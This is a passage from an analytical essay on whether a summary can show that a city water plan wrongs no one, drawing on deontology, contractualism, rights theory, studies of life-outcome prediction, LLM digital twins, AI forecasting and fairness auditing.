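A person can also do harm by keeping still. If an earthquake throws one person on top of another, and the one on top stays there until the other suffocates, that seems to be killing. MacAskill and Mogensen contrast this with a case from Warren Quinn. A man has to stay motionless to hold a net that will catch five falling people, but while he does so, dust settles on a circuit and sets off an explosion that kills someone else. They think he is permitted to stay still, though he wouldn't be if this were an ordinary killing. They say they don't know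 what makes the earthquake case different, so they aren't fully confident that their argument recommends immobility. But if it doesn't, they expect it to recommend something almost as unattractive, such as never planning anything. Unruh adds that if every option does harm, deontologists would presumably have to choose the one that does the least, which could also take over their lives.

### The non-identity problem

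Some philosophers doubt that most people in the distant future can be victims of what we do now. Gardner explains why in *A Deontological Approach to Future Consequences*, using a case adapted from Derek Parfit. A useful new technology leaves behind a chemical that people can store safely for 200 years, but then it leaks and gives many people cancer. By then, the technology has changed so many careers, meetings and conceptions that none of these people would have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say how the technology made any of them worse off.

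This is the non-identity problem, the difficulty of explaining how an act can wrong people who would not have existed without it. It depends on a comparative account of harm, on which an act harms a person only if that person would have been better off without it. On this account, the more a trip for milk changes who exists, the fewer people it can harm. The balance of reasons might then shift back towards foreseeable effects.

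MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many deontologists reject the comparative account, which also has trouble with the case of the arms trader because his victims would have died anyway. They add that the harms they have in mind fall mostly on people who would have existed in any case, such as a pedestrian hit by a driver who was born because of the trip. They expect hundreds or thousands of years to pass before everyone affected by the trip also owes their existence to it.

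That seems slow given how quickly they expect changed births to multiply, but they don't need such a long period. According to figures they cite, the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three in every 1,000 accidents are fatal, so about one motorist in 100 is involved in a fatal accident. A water plan that changed 10,000 births would lead to roughly 100 such accidents within one generation, while many people who would have existed anyway were still alive. The plan would also prevent about as many, but the harm-benefit asymmetry doesn't let deontologists offset the harms with the benefits.

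Gardner's own solution is to distinguish causal from non-causal consequences. Striking a match causes a flame, while the oxygen in the room is only a condition of it. Similarly, using the technology causes the cancers but is only a condition of the victims' existence, so their worthwhile lives are not a benefit of the technology and can't justify the cancers. Gardner defends the distinction with the example of having a child. The child would never have died if the parents had not had it, but nobody thinks its death counts against having children in the way that a child's death counts against stabbing the child.

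Gardner's distinction between causes and conditions could also block the Paralysis Argument, though Gardner is not writing about that argument. If a trip for milk is only a condition of a distant crash, the shopper has not done that harm. A deontologist could then keep both asymmetries and reject the assumption that a person who moves about is responsible for everything that would not otherwise have happened. The weakness of this reply is that Gardner offers no general test for telling causes from conditions, and leaves this to whichever theory of causation turns out to be right.

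This approach would make a summary much easier to write. The leak is a large-scale fact about a storage site, and engineers can estimate how many cancers it will cause without knowing anything about the victims. The reviewer would need that estimate but could ignore the crashes.

### When nobody's prospects get worse

Another reply is that a trip for milk makes nobody worse off in expectation. For any given person, it is as likely to prevent a distant harm as to cause one, and the shopper gets some milk. Economists call this an ex ante Pareto improvement. Where $E[u_i]$ is the expected welfare of person $i$,

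$$E[u_i \mid \text{go}] \ge E[u_i \mid \text{stay}] \quad \text{for every person } i,$$

and for at least one person the left side is greater. Since the trip is a reasonable gamble from everyone's point of view, it seems that nobody could object to it.

MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a case from Frances Kamm. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance whose AI will not let it brake for a pedestrian if a greater number of patients inside would die as a result of stopping. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong to buy it. They would judge the case the same way in a world where the law required all vehicles to drive themselves, so their objection is not that the AI stands in for a human driver.

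Unruh accepts this verdict but thinks deontologists can still appeal to people's prospects, provided they consider each kind of harm separately. A company that raises the risk of one cancer and lowers the risk of another by the same amount is still accountable for raising the first risk. The ambulance raises people's risk of being run over and lowers their risk of dying for lack of treatment. A trip to the shops, by contrast, doesn't raise anyone's risk of any distant harm.

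She compares the trip to a case in which a rock lies on the rail of a motorway bridge and is likely to fall. Ann replaces it with an identical rock that is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment. A different driver may die as a result, but no driver is in more danger than before. In another case, an officer can take vaccines from either of two stores with the same contamination problem. Choosing the more convenient store changes who gets a bad dose, but it seems permissible because nobody's risk goes up. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) concludes that if an act doesn't increase anyone's ex ante risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. This reply therefore rejects the doctrine of doing and allowing only for such acts.

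This is the most convincing reply, because it explains why poisoning the well is wrong and buying milk is not. It could also explain why one should not roll the Dice of Fortuna, if being killed by the dice is a different kind of harm from the deaths they prevent. But the verdict depends on how finely people sort harms into kinds. If "death in a traffic accident" were a single kind, the ambulance might pass the test. Unruh replies that the ambulance doesn't prevent crashes and only helps people who have already been in one. A reviewer who accepts her view would need a separate figure for each kind of harm, since an overall risk of death could hide an increase in one of them.

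MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. They think deontologists could avoid paralysis by devoting their lives to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction, because only benefits on that scale could outweigh the harms. Deontologists don't need to do this if Unruh is right, and those who did could no longer object that consequentialism demands too much.

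### One named victim or a million small risks

Unruh's reply relies on judging acts by people's prospects rather than by what finally happens to them. The difference is easier to see when the harms are immediate. Suppose a city of a million people has to choose one of three disinfectants for its water. The first is certain to kill Marta, a resident with a rare enzyme deficiency, and is harmless to everyone else. The second gives each resident an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. The third will kill the only resident who carries a certain gene, but nobody knows who that is.

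| Disinfectant | Expected deaths | Highest risk to any one person, as far as anyone knows | Chance that somebody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills Marta | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Gives everyone a small independent risk | 1 | 0.0001% | 63% |
| Kills one unknown carrier | 1 | 0.0001% | 100% |

Marta is an identified person, because the city can pick her out in advance. The victims of the other two disinfectants are statistical persons, because the city knows only the expected number of deaths. Someone who counts only expected deaths has no reason to prefer any of the three, but many people think it would be much worse to choose the one that kills Marta.

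In *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, Hare (2012) begins with ordinary wrongs that have a clear victim, such as feeding someone contaminated meat or ignoring their SOS. Hare asks whether people who don't give to charity can take comfort in the thought that no person is worse off as a result. A city official might hope for similar comfort about the second disinfectant, since nobody can name a resident it will kill.

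Contractualists, who hold that an act is right only if it can be justified to each person, disagree about how much this matters. They compare the strongest individual complaint against each option and don't add different people's complaints together. Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends an ex ante version, in which a complaint is weaker the less likely the harm was at the time of the choice. Marta's complaint is then a million times as strong as anyone's complaint against the other two disinfectants. In an ex post version, anyone who dies has a full complaint, however unlikely their death was beforehand. The second disinfectant's only advantage is then the 37 per cent chance that nobody dies.

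Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes and then criticises Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child's expected value is 8 with the first vaccine and 9.99 with the second. Anyone who cared only about one child, Ann, would choose the second for her. The same is true of every other child, so Frick concludes that the second vaccine is justifiable to all of them. The ex post view favours the first, because some children will almost certainly die if the second is used. Hare (2016), in *Should we wish well to all?*, similarly argues that if it is fine to act in one individual's expected interests,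 it is fine to do so for everyone in a group at once.

Rüger objects that the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. Someone must choose between letting him shoot the one hostage whose glass will not stop a bullet and letting him shoot at the other 25, who would survive with permanent scars. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will spare her, because her complaint is far stronger than anyone else's. But suppose the boxes are opaque and scarring reduces a person's welfare from 10 to 9.5. Each hostage's expected welfare is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view therefore implies that the chooser should let the person in the weak box die, although the harms are the same as before. Rüger thinks contractualists should find this hard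 to accept, since it sacrifices a life to spare other people much smaller harms.

The ex ante view can also give too much weight to a named person. Frick considers a trapped miner, Jones. The money needed to rescue him could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3 to 1 per cent. Frick's view favours rescuing Jones, even though the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 on average, and Frick concedes that contractualism must then be supplemented with other principles.

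### What a reviewer would have to know

If what planners owe people depends only on their ex ante prospects, a description of risks by group may be enough, provided everyone in a group faces about the same risk. All three disinfectants have "an average risk of one in a million", so a reviewer who read only that would not learn about Marta. The summary needs a separate line for people with her deficiency, but it doesn't need her name.

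Even dividing people carefully into groups may not settle a person's prospects. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that those prospects can depend on how we describe the person. The resident of 12 Mill Lane has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from the third disinfectant, while the carrier of the gene is certain to die from it, yet they may be the same person. According to the paper, nearly every policy choice allows such rival descriptions.

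How hard planners have to look for the people at risk also matters. Rüger reports that Frick would allow a vaccine that is useless for some unidentified children if identifying them would be very expensive. An AI system that could identify the carrier cheaply from medical records would remove that excuse, and the reviewer would then have to treat the carrier like Marta. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes using objective risk instead of estimated risk. The carrier's complaint would then presumably be as strong as Marta's even if nobody could identify the carrier, so a summary could omit the decisive fact through no fault of its writer.

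If ex post harm settles what planners owe, the reviewer needs to know more about who the victims are. Suppose 100 people will die in accidents if the city adopts the plan and 100 if it doesn't. These figures don't show whether the plan kills anyone, because that depends on whether they are the same 100 people. Contractualists who only want to find the strongest complaint need to know how badly the worst-off victim will fare and how likely that is, but not who the victim is. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with, which would require figures for both.

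To compensate the people it has harmed, the city needs to know who they are. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why the victims of risky but useful practices deserve compensation. Unruh avoids this problem by letting prospects determine what people may do and outcomes determine whom they must compensate. The city could then approve the second disinfectant based on a summary, set up a fund, and wait for doctors to identify the victims. But no doctor could identify someone who died in a crash that happened only because the roadworks changed who was born. Finding that victim would require a full simulation of the city both with and without the plan.

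## How much better can averages be predicted than individual lives?

Judging a plan by people's prospects means estimating those prospects, which is much harder to do accurately for one person than for a large group. When people's luck is independent, most of it cancels out in the average, as it did for total welfare. In 2017, hundreds of researchers tried to find out how much of a single life remains unpredictable in practice.

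### Six outcomes for 4,242 families

The Fragile Families study follows children born in large American cities around 2000. Its researchers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, that used the age-15 results before their release. Participants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, mostly from the child's first nine years. They also received the age-15 results for half of the families and had to predict the results for the other half.

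The six outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's grit (roughly, perseverance), eviction, material hardship, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. The organisers received valid predictions from 160 teams, and scored them by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is what happened to family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average among the families whose results the teams had seen. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0.

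The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only 11 per cent smaller than if the team had guessed the average for every child. At 0.05 it was less than 3 per cent smaller. Salganik and colleagues also tried a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome, or something close to it, at age 9. This model did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others, so the thousands of extra details added very little.

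The teams used different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the actual outcomes. The teams also failed on the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes. For eviction, they made small errors for families who had kept their homes and large errors for those who had lost them, the families a reviewer would most want to know about.

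The data left out genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy, and Salganik and colleagues warn that other outcomes, groups or time spans may be more predictable. But the low scores are hard to blame on any one team's lack of skill.

### Why the predictions failed

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) conducted 114 interviews with members of 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They focused on grades and chose many children who had done much better or much worse than the best model predicted. The main interviewer didn't know which children had done better or worse than predicted.

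They divide the error into two parts. Let $X$ be everything the forecaster has on record about a child, $Y$ the child's grades and $f(X)$ the prediction. Then

$$E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(f(X) - E[Y \mid X])^2\big].$$

The variance term, which Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error, measures how much grades differ among children with identical records. The last term, learning error, measures how far the prediction is from the average grade of children with that record. Data on more families would reduce the learning error, since forecasters could estimate those averages better. Only a different record, such as one with more questions, can reduce the irreducible error; more families or a better algorithm cannot. The error is therefore irreducible only relative to a given record. This is unrelated to computational irreducibility, which concerns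 how long a calculation takes.

Some of the information missing from a record is about events that haven't happened yet. Bella had a happy childhood, but after age 9 her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles, who attended school online, spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. The study recorded his grade average for that term, which was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, against a prediction of 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

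Other facts could have been collected in time, but nobody had asked about them. Lola's grades were better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble. The researchers asked Hennessey the right question but offered too few answers. At age 9 she said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out. The answer "not very close" grouped together children with very different prospects, just as "working" grouped sound pumps with rusty ones.

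Asking more questions wouldn't necessarily help, because each one increases the number of possible records. If the 12,942 variables had only two values each, there would be $2^{12{,}942}$ possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and considered only their separate and pairwise effects, there would be 500,500 numbers to estimate from 2,121 children. A longer questionnaire can therefore reduce irreducible error while increasing learning error. The interviews also didn't reveal a short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better.

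The interviews can't show how large each kind of error was, and the families were explaining their lives with hindsight. Lundberg and colleagues speculate that predictions from surveys of this kind will usually be poor, except over short periods or when a person's past results are a good guide to later ones. They add that this doesn't undermine research on averages. If a forecaster knew only the average for children like those in a group of 1,000, the typical error in predicting the group's average would be about 3 per cent of the standard deviation between children. But this assumes that the group lives under the same conditions as the children used to calculate the known average, and a plan is usually meant to change conditions.

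### The same inequality with different winners

Other people's choices are another source of unpredictability. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website, often called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download those they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, so the experimenters could compare how the songs' popularity developed eight times from the same starting point.

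They ran the experiment twice, once with the songs arranged randomly on a grid and once with them in order of popularity, which made the signal stronger. Both times, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among visitors who chose independently, and the stronger signal increased the inequality. Although this large-scale pattern recurred every time, the songs that benefited from it varied from world to world, and varied more with the stronger signal. The songs most popular among the independent visitors never did very badly, and the least popular never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

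The experiment shows that the winning songs could not be predicted from a description of the songs and of the audience as a whole. Salganik, Dodds and Watts make a slightly stronger claim. They call the unpredictability inherent and write that more knowledge of the songs or the listeners would not remove it. But the audiences in the eight worlds, though statistically indistinguishable, consisted of different people who arrived in a different order, so someone who could simulate every listener in turn might have predicted the winners.

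According to MIT News, Coco Krumme, Alex Pentland and colleagues later analyzed the same data and found a measure of song quality that was consistent across all the worlds. They also suggested that the layout of the sites may have contributed as much to the unpredictability as social influence did. That would help someone design a fairer music site, but a band in one of the eight worlds would still have had trouble forecasting its own sales.

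### Simulated people

Language models might do better than the Fragile Families teams because they have general knowledge about people. Several companies now sell "digital twins", language models given enough information about a real person to answer questions on that person's behalf.

In the largest test so far, Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) built a digital twin of each person by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the people and their twins the same new questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation across people between their answers and their twins' averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 when GPT-4.1 was given only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, income and religion.

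On another measure, based on the distance between the two answers, the full twins scored 0.748 out of 1, compared with 0.734 for the model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, a November 2026 study of personality questionnaires, similarly found that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured an individual, since most of the models it tested stayed close to a guess about people in general.

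The twins were also wrong about averages. On a typical outcome, their mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this makes the twins' mean about as accurate as the mean of ten real people. Adding more twins wouldn't help much, because they all run on the same model and share its errors. For example, they were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than their human counterparts were, and more willing to pay taxes for universal healthcare.

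The twins' answers also varied too little. They were less spread out than the people's answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and a twin's answer was on average closer to the answer the model gave with no personal information than to the person's own answer. Training on real answers may improve this. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, the best model's predictions were 36 per cent better aligned with the distribution of answers. But a model can match a group's distribution without correctly predicting which person gave which answer.

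*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (September 2026) reports that twins in a public collection often reproduced an experiment's average effect plausibly but contained almost no information about how individual participants would respond. The reverse also happened, so accuracy about averages and accuracy about individuals are not reliable signs of each other. When the twins' correlation with individuals is below 0.1, adding them to a human survey can reduce the variance of its result by less than 1 per cent, about as much as surveying 1 per cent more people would.

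### Predicting what a change will do on average

Twins can be wrong about average answers and still be right about average effects, because an effect is the difference between two averages, and an error that is the same in both cancels out. This is encouraging for planners, who mainly want to know what difference a plan would make.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. Correlation does not measure errors of scale, since doubling every predicted effect would leave it unchanged, and Peng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models do overestimate effects.

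Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, measured how far AI models' forecasts were from the actual results. She gave the models the plans economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all randomised trials, and used only results published after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082.

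Vivalt's figures allow a rough comparison with the Fragile Families Challenge. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, against 0.035 for the benchmark, equivalent to an $R^2$ of about 0.39. Removing the random noise in the trials' own results as well raises this to about 0.55. The Challenge's best $R^2$ for any life outcome was 0.2. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Challenge teams used 2017 methods, and because Vivalt could include only studies with detailed plans and matching results, which may be the easiest to forecast.

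The models' stated uncertainty was also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time, and for five of the six models the ranges contained it between 75 and 83 per cent of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a reviewer who gets a range along with the forecast has some warning of when not to rely on it.

Forecasts of average effects are less reliable for some of the questions that matter most to a reviewer. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) correctly predicted 78 per cent of the results of 276 field experiments, but were less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions.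 In an interaction, the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a higher water price hurts renters more than owners. A model may therefore correctly predict the average effect of the higher price across a city but get its effect on renters wrong.

### Forecasting tournaments

In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems assign probabilities to future events, mostly large-scale ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier, they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

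The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about people with exceptional forecasting records, but the institute last collected their forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate. *Not So Fast*, from the forecasting company Good Judgment, criticises the choice of questions, many of which come from standard data series such as interest rates, share prices and temperatures. One question was about individuals, and asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, but few people have such long statistical records.

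Calibration is more informative than a tie between people and bots, which doesn't show how predictable the events were. If forecasters are well calibrated, about 30 per cent of the events to which they give a 30 per cent chance should happen. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

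Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts, so it can be perfect even when the forecaster knows nothing about the individual cases. If 60 of 1,000 families will lose their homes, a forecaster who gives every family a 6 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but can't tell a social worker which families to visit.

### Promising that no one will lose

Suppose the water plan introduces a new tariff for 10,000 renters, and its summary includes a promise that no renter will be worse off than without the plan. The best evidence for this might be a trial in which 60 per cent of renters on the new tariff kept up with their bills, against 50 per cent on the old one. The tariff may have helped 10 per cent of renters keep up and harmed nobody, but the same figures would result if it helped 50 per cent and caused another 40 per cent to fall behind. The trial alone can't distinguish these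 cases, because nobody can observe the same renter on both tariffs at once. So even a perfect forecast of the average effect would not justify the promise.

Even if each of the 10,000 renters independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of not losing, the chance that none of them lost would be $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or less than one in 20,000. A forecast that about ten would lose would be quite safe, but the Fragile Families results suggest that the city would have little success in identifying those ten beforehand.

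A simulation of the renters could make the promise look better than it is. Suppose the renters' gains follow a bell curve with an average of one unit and a standard deviation of one unit, so that about 16 per cent of them lose. A simulation with the right average but half the spread would show about 2 per cent losing. These figures are only an illustration, because Peng and colleagues measured the spread of answers, not gains. But a simulation with too little spread would undercount the losers whenever the average gain is positive.

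The planner could instead estimate how many people will lose and how much they might lose, with a range for each estimate and separate figures for groups known to face higher risks. The city's promises are more credible when they concern things it controls. It sets the tariff, so it can guarantee that no renter's bill will go up, and anyone can check this against 10,000 bills. That guarantee doesn't cover a renter who loses his job when the old pumping station closes.

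## Can a summary show that a plan violates no one's rights?

Rights can be modeled as promises about one's own conduct or as promises about everything that happens afterwards, and philosophers disagree about which model is better. A city makes the first kind of promise when it guarantees that no renter's bill will go up, and the second when it guarantees that no renter will be worse off. A reviewer has to take a side to some extent, because under the first model they check the plan's own steps and under the second they check its consequences.

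### Rights as limits on means

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called rights side-constraints, meaning limits on how people may pursue any goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes respect for individual rights as his key standard for judging what a state does. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* explains that he held we don't decide whether to respect a right by calculating the effects. He thought that treating rights as goals misunderstands them. Someone who did so would try to minimise the total number of violations, and would therefore violate one person's right if that prevented two other violations.

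Suppose a sheriff can stop a mob from killing several innocent people only by killing one innocent person himself. Nozick holds that the sheriff may not do this. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, the sheriff doesn't face a conflict of duties, because the constraint forbids killing but doesn't require anyone to prevent killings by others. Nozick's reason is that people are separate, and using one person to benefit others ignores that "his is the only life he has" (quoted in Essential Scholars, 2022).

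A reviewer who shares this view can find many violations by reading the plan. Suppose the water plan involves flooding a farm whose owner refuses to sell, and telling residents that a drought is worse than it is so that they will use less water. The reviewer can spot both problems without a forecast, because neither depends on how many people will drink from the new reservoir or what the farmer does with the rest of his life. A longer plan has more steps to check, but the number of steps doesn't grow as the plan's effects spread through later generations.

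But steps can be described in more or less detail. "Obtain residents' consent to the new meters" could involve an honest leaflet or a dishonest one, and a plan may leave that choice to a contractor or an AI system. The reviewer then needs either a fuller description of the step or a rule against carrying it out dishonestly. Whether a step violates a right can also depend on particular facts, such as who owns the farm and what the owner has agreed to. These facts are about named people, but they are already true, so someone can look them up.

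This approach works best for rights against particular means, such as deception, confinement or the taking of property. The right not to be killed is harder to check. The step "add the disinfectant" doesn't show that it will kill Marta, the resident with the enzyme deficiency. The reviewer can learn this only from someone who has studied what the disinfectant does to people.

### Rights as protection against results

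Amartya Sen defended the other model, which counts the fulfilment of rights among the goals of action. The University of Virginia lecture slides *Nozick on Rights* (2019) give a version of his main example. Donna knows that ten racists are following Ali to beat him up. She can warn him only by breaking into his house and finding a note of where he is. A strict side-constraint on entering people's homes forbids this. Under Sen's model, Donna can weigh the break-in against the beating, which is much worse.

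A right to safe drinking water fits Sen's model well. If a household's tap water is unsafe, the household has lost what the right protects, whether the cause was poison, a budget cut or a crack nobody noticed. A list of the plan's steps won't reveal these losses, so the reviewer has to look for them in the plan's consequences.

Oddly, treating rights as goals can make a summary easier to write. If violations can be weighed against one another and against other benefits, the reviewer needs only the expected number of each kind and some idea of how bad each kind is. That fits in ten pages. The hardest view for a reviewer combines the two models and holds that people have a right to a certain result and that no benefit to others can outweigh a violation. Let $v_i$ be 1 if the plan violates the right of person $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The plan is then acceptable only if

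$$v_i = 0 \quad \text{for every person } i,$$

and a low average of the $v_i$ is no substitute.

In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen argues that many human rights are rights to capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something, such as being well nourished. But he says that rights to a fair process don't fit this account. If a city cuts off a resident's water without a hearing, the resident has a complaint even if a hearing would have led to the same decision. A reviewer could find this violation in the plan's procedures but not in its outcomes.

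### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an AI system simulates households under the plan, and a test flags any household that goes without safe water. It runs $n$ independent cases and flags none. If the true rate of violations is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would happen only one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

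The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean cases, the violation rate could still be one in a thousand. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean cases. If the plan affects ten million people, that rate still means ten violations on average.

It takes far more than that to make "nobody" likely. A 95 per cent chance that none of ten million people suffers a violation requires a rate below about one in 195 million. To establish this from clean cases alone, the system would have to simulate some 580 million people, or 58 for every person affected, without finding a violation. Even then, the reviewer would know only that a violation is unlikely.

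The bound applies to the rate inside the simulation. Extending it to real cases assumes that the simulated ones resemble them, which is a bigger assumption than it looks. The simulated cases may be independent draws, but they come from one model and share its mistakes, as the digital twins do. If the model leaves out the lead solder in old pipes, it will produce no cases of lead poisoning, whether it simulates three million households or three billion.

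It follows from rule 128 itself that a stretch of black cells shrinks, so nobody has to run the rule millions of times to find out. Engineers can sometimes build a similar guarantee into a city. If every home had a water valve that physically could not close past a trickle, they could tell from the valve's design, without sampling any households, that no remote command could cut off a home completely. The guarantee covers only what the valve does, so a burst main would still leave people without water.

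### Harm that group figures hide

A reviewer who can't check everyone can ask for figures broken down by group. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a reduced water tariff for poor households, and the city approves 600 of them.

| Approved | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 0 of 100 | 240 of 300 | 60% |
| White applicants | 240 of 300 | 120 of 300 | 60% |
| All applicants | 60% | 60% | 60% |

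A report by sex would show a 60 per cent approval rate for both women and men, and a report by race would show the same rate for both Black and white applicants. Both reports would be accurate, but neither would show that the city had refused every Black woman who applied.

Michael Kearns and colleagues studied this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). They named it after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. There are too many combinations of characteristics to solve the problem by reporting every one. A group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each characteristic, so 20 yes-or-no characteristics give $3^{20}$ combinations, about 3.5 billion.

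An auditor therefore has to search for the worst-treated group without listing them all. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to the standard machine-learning problem of using rules from a fixed set to predict something slightly better than chance. Suppose the city approves half of all applicants but refuses everyone in a group that makes up a tenth of them. Someone who guesses "refused" for members of the group and "approved" for everyone else will be right 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a coin toss. Conversely, any rule that beats the coin toss picks out people whom the city treats differently.

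*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes this problem as hard in the worst case but manageable with ordinary machine-learning methods. An auditor can therefore prove that a group is mistreated by finding it, but a search that finds no such group may have missed one. The pattern in the table also occurs in practice, in a less extreme form. The survey cites a 2019 study in which common methods for making algorithms fair often equalised results for each characteristic separately but left substantial differences between groups defined by combinations of characteristics.

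Even a perfect search would not protect Marta. The definition in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* multiplies the gap between a group's approval rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. For the Black women in the table, this gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, which a strict auditor would reject. For a group of one in a city of a million, the product can't exceed 0.000001. This weighting is statistically reasonable, since nobody can estimate an approval rate from one applicant, but it means the standard concerns groups rather than each person's rights.

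### Forecasts that pass a stated list of tests

The previous section's forecaster, who gave each of 1,000 families a 6 per cent chance of losing their home, was perfectly calibrated but no help to a social worker. Suppose that 30 of the 60 families who lost their homes were among the 100 who had been behind on their rent. A forecaster who also had to be calibrated for families behind on their rent would have to give them a 30 per cent chance and the others about 3 per cent, so the social worker would at least know which families to help first.

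In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turned this idea into a general standard called multicalibration. One first chooses a collection of groups $G$, which may overlap. If $p(X)$ is the forecast for a person $X$ and $Y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the forecasts should satisfy

$$E[\,Y \mid p(X) = v,\ X \in g\,] \approx v \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ in } G \text{ and every forecast } v.$$

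One way to produce such forecasts is to start with any forecasts and look for a group in which, say, 30 per cent of the people given a 6 per cent chance of losing their homes lose them. The forecaster corrects those forecasts and looks for another such group. Each correction reduces the average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process ends after a limited number of corrections.

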